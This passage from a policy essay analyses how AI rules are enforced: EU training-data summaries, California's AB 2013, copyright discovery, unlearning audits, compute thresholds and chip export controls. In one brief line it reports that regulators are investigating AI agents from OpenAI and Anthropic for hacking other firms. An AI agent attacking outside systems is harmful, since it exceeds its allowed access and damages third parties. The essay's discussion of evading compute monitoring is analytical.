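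Little changed in the following months. In March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still counted only four providers, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, criticised OpenAI, Google and xAI for publishing nothing in the required form. Some companies offered a paragraph instead. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes one from Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro. That paragraph lists broad categories such as synthetic data.

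By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, 39 public summaries had been published, and researchers thought about 20 more were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The latest list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

#### Whether the deadline caused the rise

The deterrence view predicts such a rise, but the rise could have other causes. Companies kept releasing models, and each new model needed a summary. If the lab is right about which models need one, providers had published about two-thirds of the summaries by August (39 of 59) and a slightly smaller share by the latest list (80 of 126). The latest count also includes nine of Microsoft's older Phi models, whose summaries are not due until August 2027.

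Some documents may have existed before anyone noticed them. The lab found OpenAI's document on a general help page about the AI Act and came across others by accident. Companies may also have needed time to understand the template, as Google and OpenAI told journalists in January. The researchers' own publicity could have embarrassed some companies into publishing.

The list has no summaries for six Claude models that Anthropic released after the duty began, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, but it has them for Opus 4.7 and the models that followed. Anthropic seems to have changed its practice as enforcement approached, without going back to add the missing summaries. If the company had only needed time to understand the template, it could have used it for the older models too.

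The approaching deadline is therefore probably the main reason that large providers started to publish, but the size of its effect is uncertain because there is no similar group of providers without a deadline. The first year is also a reason not to expect much from an unenforced duty. The companies published nothing in the required form for months, even though the violation was public, they had compliance staff, and most of the large ones had signed the code of practice.

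#### What the summaries contain

Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on up to 242 criteria, such as whether it names the provider and lists its data sources. Each criterion earns full, half or no credit, and important criteria carry more weight. They use the results to give one grade for transparency, which covers how clear and complete the information is, and another for usefulness, which covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

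| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The best grades went to small providers with little reason to withhold information. Bria AI, for example, says that it trained only on licensed data, so it has to give relatively few details in the template. A poor grade doesn't prove a violation, because the method treats optional fields as compulsory.

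But some of the gaps are hard to excuse. Under the template, providers are meant to name the web domains they collected from, but in August the lab found none that had named specific websites. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher couldn't look up whether its pages were included. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. For instance, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had collected from.

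All these checks cover only what a summary contains. The lab can see an empty field, but it can't verify a completed one because it has no access to the training data. A developer that left the forbidden books out of an otherwise detailed summary could still receive an A. The chance of detection is therefore close to 100 percent for a missing summary and may be close to zero for a false one. As with signed statements in general, a false summary puts the developer at risk mainly if an employee or a court reveals the real records.

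### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had contacted companies that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine for not replying.

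These requests can give the Office evidence it could not get from the model. But choosing companies this way rewards vague summaries, because a provider that publishes something and replies politely attracts less attention than one that stays silent.

No fine over training data had become public by early December 2026, but the requests may have had some effect. In early August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The lab's latest list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It is not publicly known whether those companies received a request, and they may have been preparing their summaries already.

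The Office's few enforcement staff also have to handle matters other than training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by mid-October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms. If the Office has to choose, it will reasonably investigate a hacking incident before an incomplete list of websites.

### California's AB 2013

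California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post on their websites a description of their training data, including its sources, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material.

The filings are harder to compare than the EU summaries because the law sets no format. They can also be accurate but unhelpful. Copyright protects nearly every recent text as soon as it is written, so a developer that collected text from the web can truthfully say that its data includes copyrighted material, but an author can't learn from this whether her own book was used. Shen and colleagues argue that she would need to be able to ask whether a particular work is in the training set, which neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act lets her do.

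Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, raises a different objection to both laws: disclosing what is in a dataset won't make companies accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. This criticism is fair if the aim is to understand why a model behaves badly, but a publisher that wants to know whether a company copied its books mostly needs a list of what the dataset contains.

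AB 2013 also lacks a clear enforcer. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure rather than the copying, and they could not claim the penalties.

Honest disclosure can help copyright holders sue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars over pirated books. Suppose a lawsuit would cost a developer that much, and the penalty for not disclosing is 2,500 dollars and certain. The developer then saves money on average by saying nothing if disclosure would raise the chance of the lawsuit by more than 1 in 600,000. Even if a court counted every day of a year as a separate violation, the penalties would total only about 900,000 dollars, which would raise that threshold to about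 0.06 percentage points.

### How lawsuits bring records to light

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. This stage, called discovery, lets authors get the evidence that a model's answers can't provide.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over a known collection of pirated books. The company's records then showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, most of them from two other collections. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that American copyright law permitted both training on the books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, because both were fair use. But he held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library from pirated copies.

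Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a trial could have ruined Anthropic. The company settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

The case depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, not on a membership test. Downloads leave evidence in logs and messages. This is the kind of shift recommended under the fourth view.

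How strongly the settlement deters piracy depends on whether the payment is averaged over the files it covered or over all seven million. If buying and scanning a book costs 30 dollars and being caught pirating it costs 3,000, buying is cheaper once the chance of being caught exceeds 1 percent. But the settlement covered only about 7 percent of the files, partly because it excluded duplicates and books that lacked a timely American copyright registration. Averaged over all the files, the payment is about 214 dollars each, and buying is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds 14 percent. Investors had just valued Anthropic at 183 billion dollars, so a company in its position might even consider such a settlement an acceptable price for getting the books early.

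Discovery in one case can also help other copyright holders. In January 2026, a group of music publishers filed a new suit against Anthropic, saying they had learned from the *Bartz* case that the company had also pirated works containing their songs. One lawsuit can thus raise the chance that violations unknown to its plaintiffs are detected, much as one fine changed what many paper mills expected.

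Courts can go further and let copyright holders inspect the training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact phrases may miss paraphrases and translations. In other cases, the model's answers have been enough evidence. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 after ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. But in Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of an image generator because it couldn't show that the training took place there.

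Private lawsuits are an uneven substitute for a regulator. They favour authors with registered works and lawyers, and they target companies that can pay. They also give developers a reason to keep fewer records and publish vaguer summaries, although a company that destroys evidence during a case risks further penalties. In the United States, a developer that buys the books it trains on may not be breaking the law, so lawsuits there can't enforce a publisher's refusal to allow training as they might in Europe.

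### Audits of deletion from trained models

The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy files, but not to remove what its models had learned from them. Privacy law may require more. In the EU, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but deleting the stored copy doesn't remove its influence on a trained model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch. However, it can make the model less accurate, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has done it.

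Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model an auditor who checks such deletions. Let ε measure how much of the data's influence remains, with zero meaning complete deletion. In a simplified version of the model, a single test catches the violation with probability 1 − e^(−ε). If the auditor runs m independent tests and one failure is enough, the detection probability is

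p = 1 − e^(−m × ε).

If F is the fine and k the cost of a test, the auditor's expected surplus is p × F − m × k. The first bit of testing brings in about ε × F, so testing is worthwhile only if

ε > k / F.

If the fine is 200,000 euros and each test costs 10,000 euros, the auditor runs no tests when ε is below 0.05.

| Remaining influence, ε | Chance that one test catches it | Best number of tests | Overall chance of detection |
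|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | about 7 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 39% | about 5 | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | about 3 | 95% |

The auditor tests most when violations are moderately hard to detect. Flagrant violations take few tests to catch, and subtle ones aren't worth testing for. As a result, the auditor may do best to run fewer tests when many people ask for deletion and fines are high. Complying with more requests hurts the model more, so the company deletes less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch.

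In equilibrium, however, the auditor never stops testing completely. If the company expected no tests, it would ignore deletion requests, and these violations would be so easy to detect that the auditor would start testing again. The inspection game works the same way.

This reassuring result assumes that a single test will always catch a company that deletes nothing. That is doubtful, because membership tests perform poorly on language models. Suppose the best available test catches such a company only 3 percent of the time. With the same fine and cost, a test brings in an average of 6,000 euros in fines but costs 10,000. The auditor stops testing, the company stops deleting, and neither has a reason to change. The study's experiments don't resolve the doubt, because they used a small program for recognising handwritten digits rather than a language model.

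A fine above about 333,000 euros would make the 3 percent test worthwhile, but only if the authority imposed it. Lin and colleagues cite figures showing that just 1.3 percent of investigations by European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. They also find that each further increase in the fine improves deletion by less than the last.

In the model, announcing the number of tests in advance always leaves the auditor better off, because the auditor can take the company's reaction into account. But an auditor who cares mainly about the balance of fines and costs will announce fewer tests, and the company will then delete less thoroughly.

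Running more tests to make up for weak ones also increases false positives. If each test wrongly fails a compliant company 5 percent of the time, about 30 percent of compliant companies would fail at least one of seven independent tests. An auditor could treat a failed test as a reason to examine the company's deletion records rather than as proof of a violation, much as ICLR did with AI detectors.

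## Limits on private computing power

An auditor can test a model that a company sells, but not one that someone keeps in his basement and has shown to nobody. To stop him, an authority has to find his hardware, notice his electricity use or hear about him from someone. Its chance of doing so depends mainly on the size of the computation and on exactly what the rule forbids.

A reporting duty allows training runs of any size but requires developers to tell the authorities about large ones. A cap forbids runs above a certain size, or requires a licence for them. A hardware limit restricts the chips that people may own or use, whatever the purpose. Chips are easier to check than runs, because somebody made and sold them and they still exist after the run ends. But a hardware limit also affects people who have no interest in training AI models, such as film studios and climate scientists.

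### Current thresholds and proposed bans

The main compute thresholds now in force impose duties on developers rather than banning training runs. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A federal order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters of very roughly 100,000 leading chips, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

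Developers can estimate how many operations a run takes from the model's size:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold and below California's. Anyone could check that calculation, but most leading developers now keep both figures secret, so outsiders have to guess.

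The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would go much further. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill in September 2026. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, or could do after easy modification, and contains no compute figure. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

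Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do this, so by their account the bill would cover AI that companies already use. The ban on possession could also cover someone who had only downloaded such a model.

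Other proposals limit computing directly. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the same institute, suggested in a 2025 book that nobody should have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Both proposals would still allow a person to keep a few processors at home.

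In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Sanders's earlier data-centre bill would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The ban would be easy to monitor, because nobody can hide a building site of that size for long, but it would not affect chips already installed.

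### How visibility falls with scale

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical peak. The time a run takes is then

seconds = operations / (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

In the table, each chip is assumed to use 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and to cost $2.50 an hour to rent.

| Operations | Chips | Time | Power | Cost of renting the chips |
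|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | about 290 days | 14 megawatts | $174 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | about 29 days | 1.4 megawatts | $1.7 million |
| 10²² | 10 | about 29 days | 14 kilowatts | $17,000 |

The largest of these runs uses as much electricity as a small town. The owner needs a large grid connection, a supplier willing to sell 10,000 chips, and a building with cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The owner also needs staff. If 200 people know about an illegal run and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 98 percent.

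A training run on 1,000 chips could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre, where it would look much like the other customers' work. Ten chips would fit in a garage and use nearly 10 megawatt-hours over the month, about as much as an American home uses in a year. The power company might notice but would have no obvious way to tell AI training from cryptocurrency mining or a heated greenhouse.

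A ten-thousandfold reduction in scale therefore lowers the probability of detection from close to 1 to close to 0. The deterrence condition is easy to meet for a company with a 14-megawatt data centre, but even a long prison sentence does little to deter the man in the basement if he is confident that nobody will look.

### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold is set in operations, but legislators worry about what the finished model can do, and developers need fewer operations every year to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5 × 10²³ in three years (10²⁶ / 6³).

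| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 95,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 440 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 12 |

If the trend held, legislators could keep the threshold at the same level of capability by cutting it sixfold every year, but within about five years they would be trying to regulate computers that people keep in their garages. Better chips would make this happen sooner.

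Progress may be slower for individuals using their own hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past algorithmic progress came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. The leading companies also keep many of their methods secret. But an individual can download an existing model and train it further, which usually takes far fewer operations than building it did.

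Compute thresholds are already missing capable models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at around 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both could be right if a few Claude models took far more operations than the rest. One reader on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than 10²⁶.

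Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models, and that the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sacks objects that 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded ones. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that a draft bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is probably right if the number never changes, because computing gets cheaper and start-ups will train larger models. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently while covering more and more ordinary ones.

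Some researchers would therefore measure the model instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers this a better basis than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss is also much harder for outsiders to observe than a data centre, because measuring it requires access to the model.

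### Checking an agreement between states

The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose cover only very large runs. A state would declare what it uses its large data centres for, and inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- that the declared models came from the declared training
- that those models meet the agreed rules, for example by passing safety tests
- that the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did
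- that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Three of the layers are technical. Security features inside chips could record what the chips do, devices on the cables could copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure how much power a data centre draws. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

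Inspectors could use power readings to check known data centres. At the rate used above, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If the sensors show that the chips ran at full load and the operator declares only 10²⁶ operations, inspectors can ask what the other 3 × 10²⁵ were for. Smaller runs are harder to find this way. Dean and Larsen think that good logs and audits could limit the error in company reports to about 6 percent. For this data centre, that would be nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to hide several runs that the draft treaty bans.

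The six layers are supposed to back each other up, and Baker's group argues that each could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it. If each layer caught only 30 percent of violations, and they failed independently, together they would catch about 88 percent (1 − 0.7⁶), so one weak layer would do little damage.

One poorly monitored route can weaken the whole inspection system, because the violator chooses which route to take. Suppose inspectors would detect a false claim about a declared run 95 percent of the time, undeclared work in a known data centre 90 percent of the time, and a hidden data centre 20 percent of the time. A state that intends to cheat will build the hidden data centre, so the chance of detection is 20 percent, and better checks on declared runs don't raise it. Devices attached to known chips can't monitor chips that inspectors have never found, so detecting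 a hidden data centre depends heavily on sales records and human informants.

Small clusters make limits on computing power harder to monitor. If factories have produced 10 million powerful chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them, 100,000 are missing. Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of finding these in one secret data centre, but less chance if they were spread across 10,000 garages with ten chips each. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the famous companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total.

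Anthropic's figures worry people who favour such agreements. backslashN thinks they count against plans to publish advances in training methods and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Another reader concluded that secret projects are easier than the planners assumed, so a pause could not last as long. This depends on how much computing power the most dangerous capabilities will need, which nobody knows yet.

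### What chip export controls have achieved

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of limits on AI hardware. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks if gathered in one place. The wide range reflects how little was known about the smuggling. A single American export officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, through which many of the chips passed.

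Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 4 percent of the central estimate for 2024. On the same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in the case, to approved customers in China. A smuggler might reasonably infer that the rule was negotiable, and the government had less reason to expect companies to treat a violation as a serious wrong.

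The controls nonetheless changed what Chinese companies could do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smuggled chips are expensive, come without the manufacturer's support and are hard to buy in the quantities that a large data centre needs. A rule with many undetected violations can still work by making the forbidden activity slower and more expensive. This effect is weaker when a buyer needs only ten chips, because one successful purchase is enough.

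Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A data centre has an address and customer contracts, so officials have something to inspect. It is too early to tell how well the rule works.

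### What chip makers and cloud firms can see

Companies that make or rent out chips are well placed to control who uses them. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. But a chip maker usually knows only the first buyer. After a few resales, it may not know where a chip is or how it is being used.

A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a request and timing the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request is at most about 500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location check on exported chips. Nvidia has opposed compulsory tracking and remote shutdown, partly because attackers might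 exploit them, though it has developed optional software that lets data-centre operators locate their chips. Location checks wouldn't reveal what a chip's owner is training.

Manufacturers have also tried to block particular uses of their products. In 2021, Nvidia designed some gaming cards to slow down when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one card, and by 2022 miners had a tool that bypassed it completely. Millions of private owners have a reason to look for such flaws, and one who finds a flaw can share it with the rest. Gaming cards are a problem for any hardware limit, because perhaps fifty of the best ones can do the work of ten data-centre chips, and anyone can buy them in a shop.

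Cloud firms know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can often tell from the traffic between chips whether a customer is training a large model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. A 2025 Senate bill would require the government to plan for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud services, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, providers' reports would add a useful second account of the facts, much as employers' reports do for tax. A run of 10²² operations costs a customer 17,000 dollars, which is too ordinary a sum to stand out. To find such runs, a provider would have to examine what thousands of ordinary customers were computing, and many of them pay for the assurance that it won't. Like other gatekeepers,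 it might also turn away harmless customers to be safe.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept this limit for their proposal, which concerns AI companies and treats activities that use little computing power as negligible. That is sensible for a rule meant to slow the leading companies, but it does not restrict a man working on a computer in his basement.

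### Searching private homes

If someone owns his chips, no cloud firm can report him, and the authorities have to look for signs from outside the house. A rack of AI chips gives off heat, as do the lamps used to grow cannabis, which American police have detected this way before. In 1991, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis at home in Oregon. They examined his electricity records and pointed a thermal camera at the house, which showed unusual heat from his growing lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that using the camera was a search and that the agents should have had a warrant.

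Electricity meter readings have less legal protection. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that an Illinois city conducted a search when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting the data for prosecutions. Officials who used such readings to look for illegal training runs might lose that defence.

Even if officers could legally search homes, they would mostly search the wrong ones. Suppose a country has 40 million homes, and in 40 of them somebody is illegally training a model. If a program that monitors electricity use flags 90 percent of those 40 homes and only 0.1 percent of the rest, it flags 36 violators and about 40,000 other households. Officers would search more than 1,100 homes for each violator they found. They could narrow the list by checking who had bought powerful graphics cards,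 but most buyers use them to play games.

Officers who can search only a few of the 40,000 flagged homes have to choose which ones, and the flag gives them a pretext to enter the home of someone they dislike or suspect of something else. Cannabis arrests fell far more heavily on Black users than on White users. A ban on possessing AI models with loosely defined traits would add to the danger, because if millions of people had such a model on a laptop, prosecutors could charge almost any of them.

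Some legislators want to rule out such enforcement in advance. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, has promoted a similar model law.

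These laws may matter less than their name suggests. A state cannot block a valid federal ban, and preventing a catastrophe would presumably count as a compelling interest. But Montana's test would make it hard for the state to register every owner of eight chips merely because one owner might do something dangerous. The federal government also cannot order state police to enforce federal law, so federal agents would have to carry out any searches in Montana themselves.

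### Whether partial compliance is enough

Supporters of strict limits reply that the usual comparison with tax or cannabis is misleading. A tax authority that misses one evader in five still collects most of the money, whereas a single undetected training run might produce a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. They argue that even intrusive enforcement could therefore be justified. But if a single undetected run could be so harmful, that also counts against the rule, because a ban that misses one violation in five might fail completely.

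Which of these is right depends on how dangerous each violation is. Suppose 100 groups would train a dangerous model if it were legal, and a ban stops 80 of them. If each remaining run independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the ban reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe from 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) to 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰), which would justify a great deal of expense and some intrusion. If each run has a 20 percent chance, the ban reduces the chance only from almost 100 percent to about 99 percent, so people would give up privacy and useful research for almost no protection.

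Real projects differ in how dangerous they are. For now, the most capable models come from organisations with large data centres, where detection works best. A cap that reaches only these organisations could therefore prevent most of the danger even if it missed most violators. Its protection would weaken as smaller runs caught up. At a sixfold yearly gain, a project in a garage could match today's 10²⁶ run in about five years, or later if progress is slower at small scale. The cap would still have given governments time to prepare defences that work even if such projects go undetected, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA and repairing the software that attackers would target.
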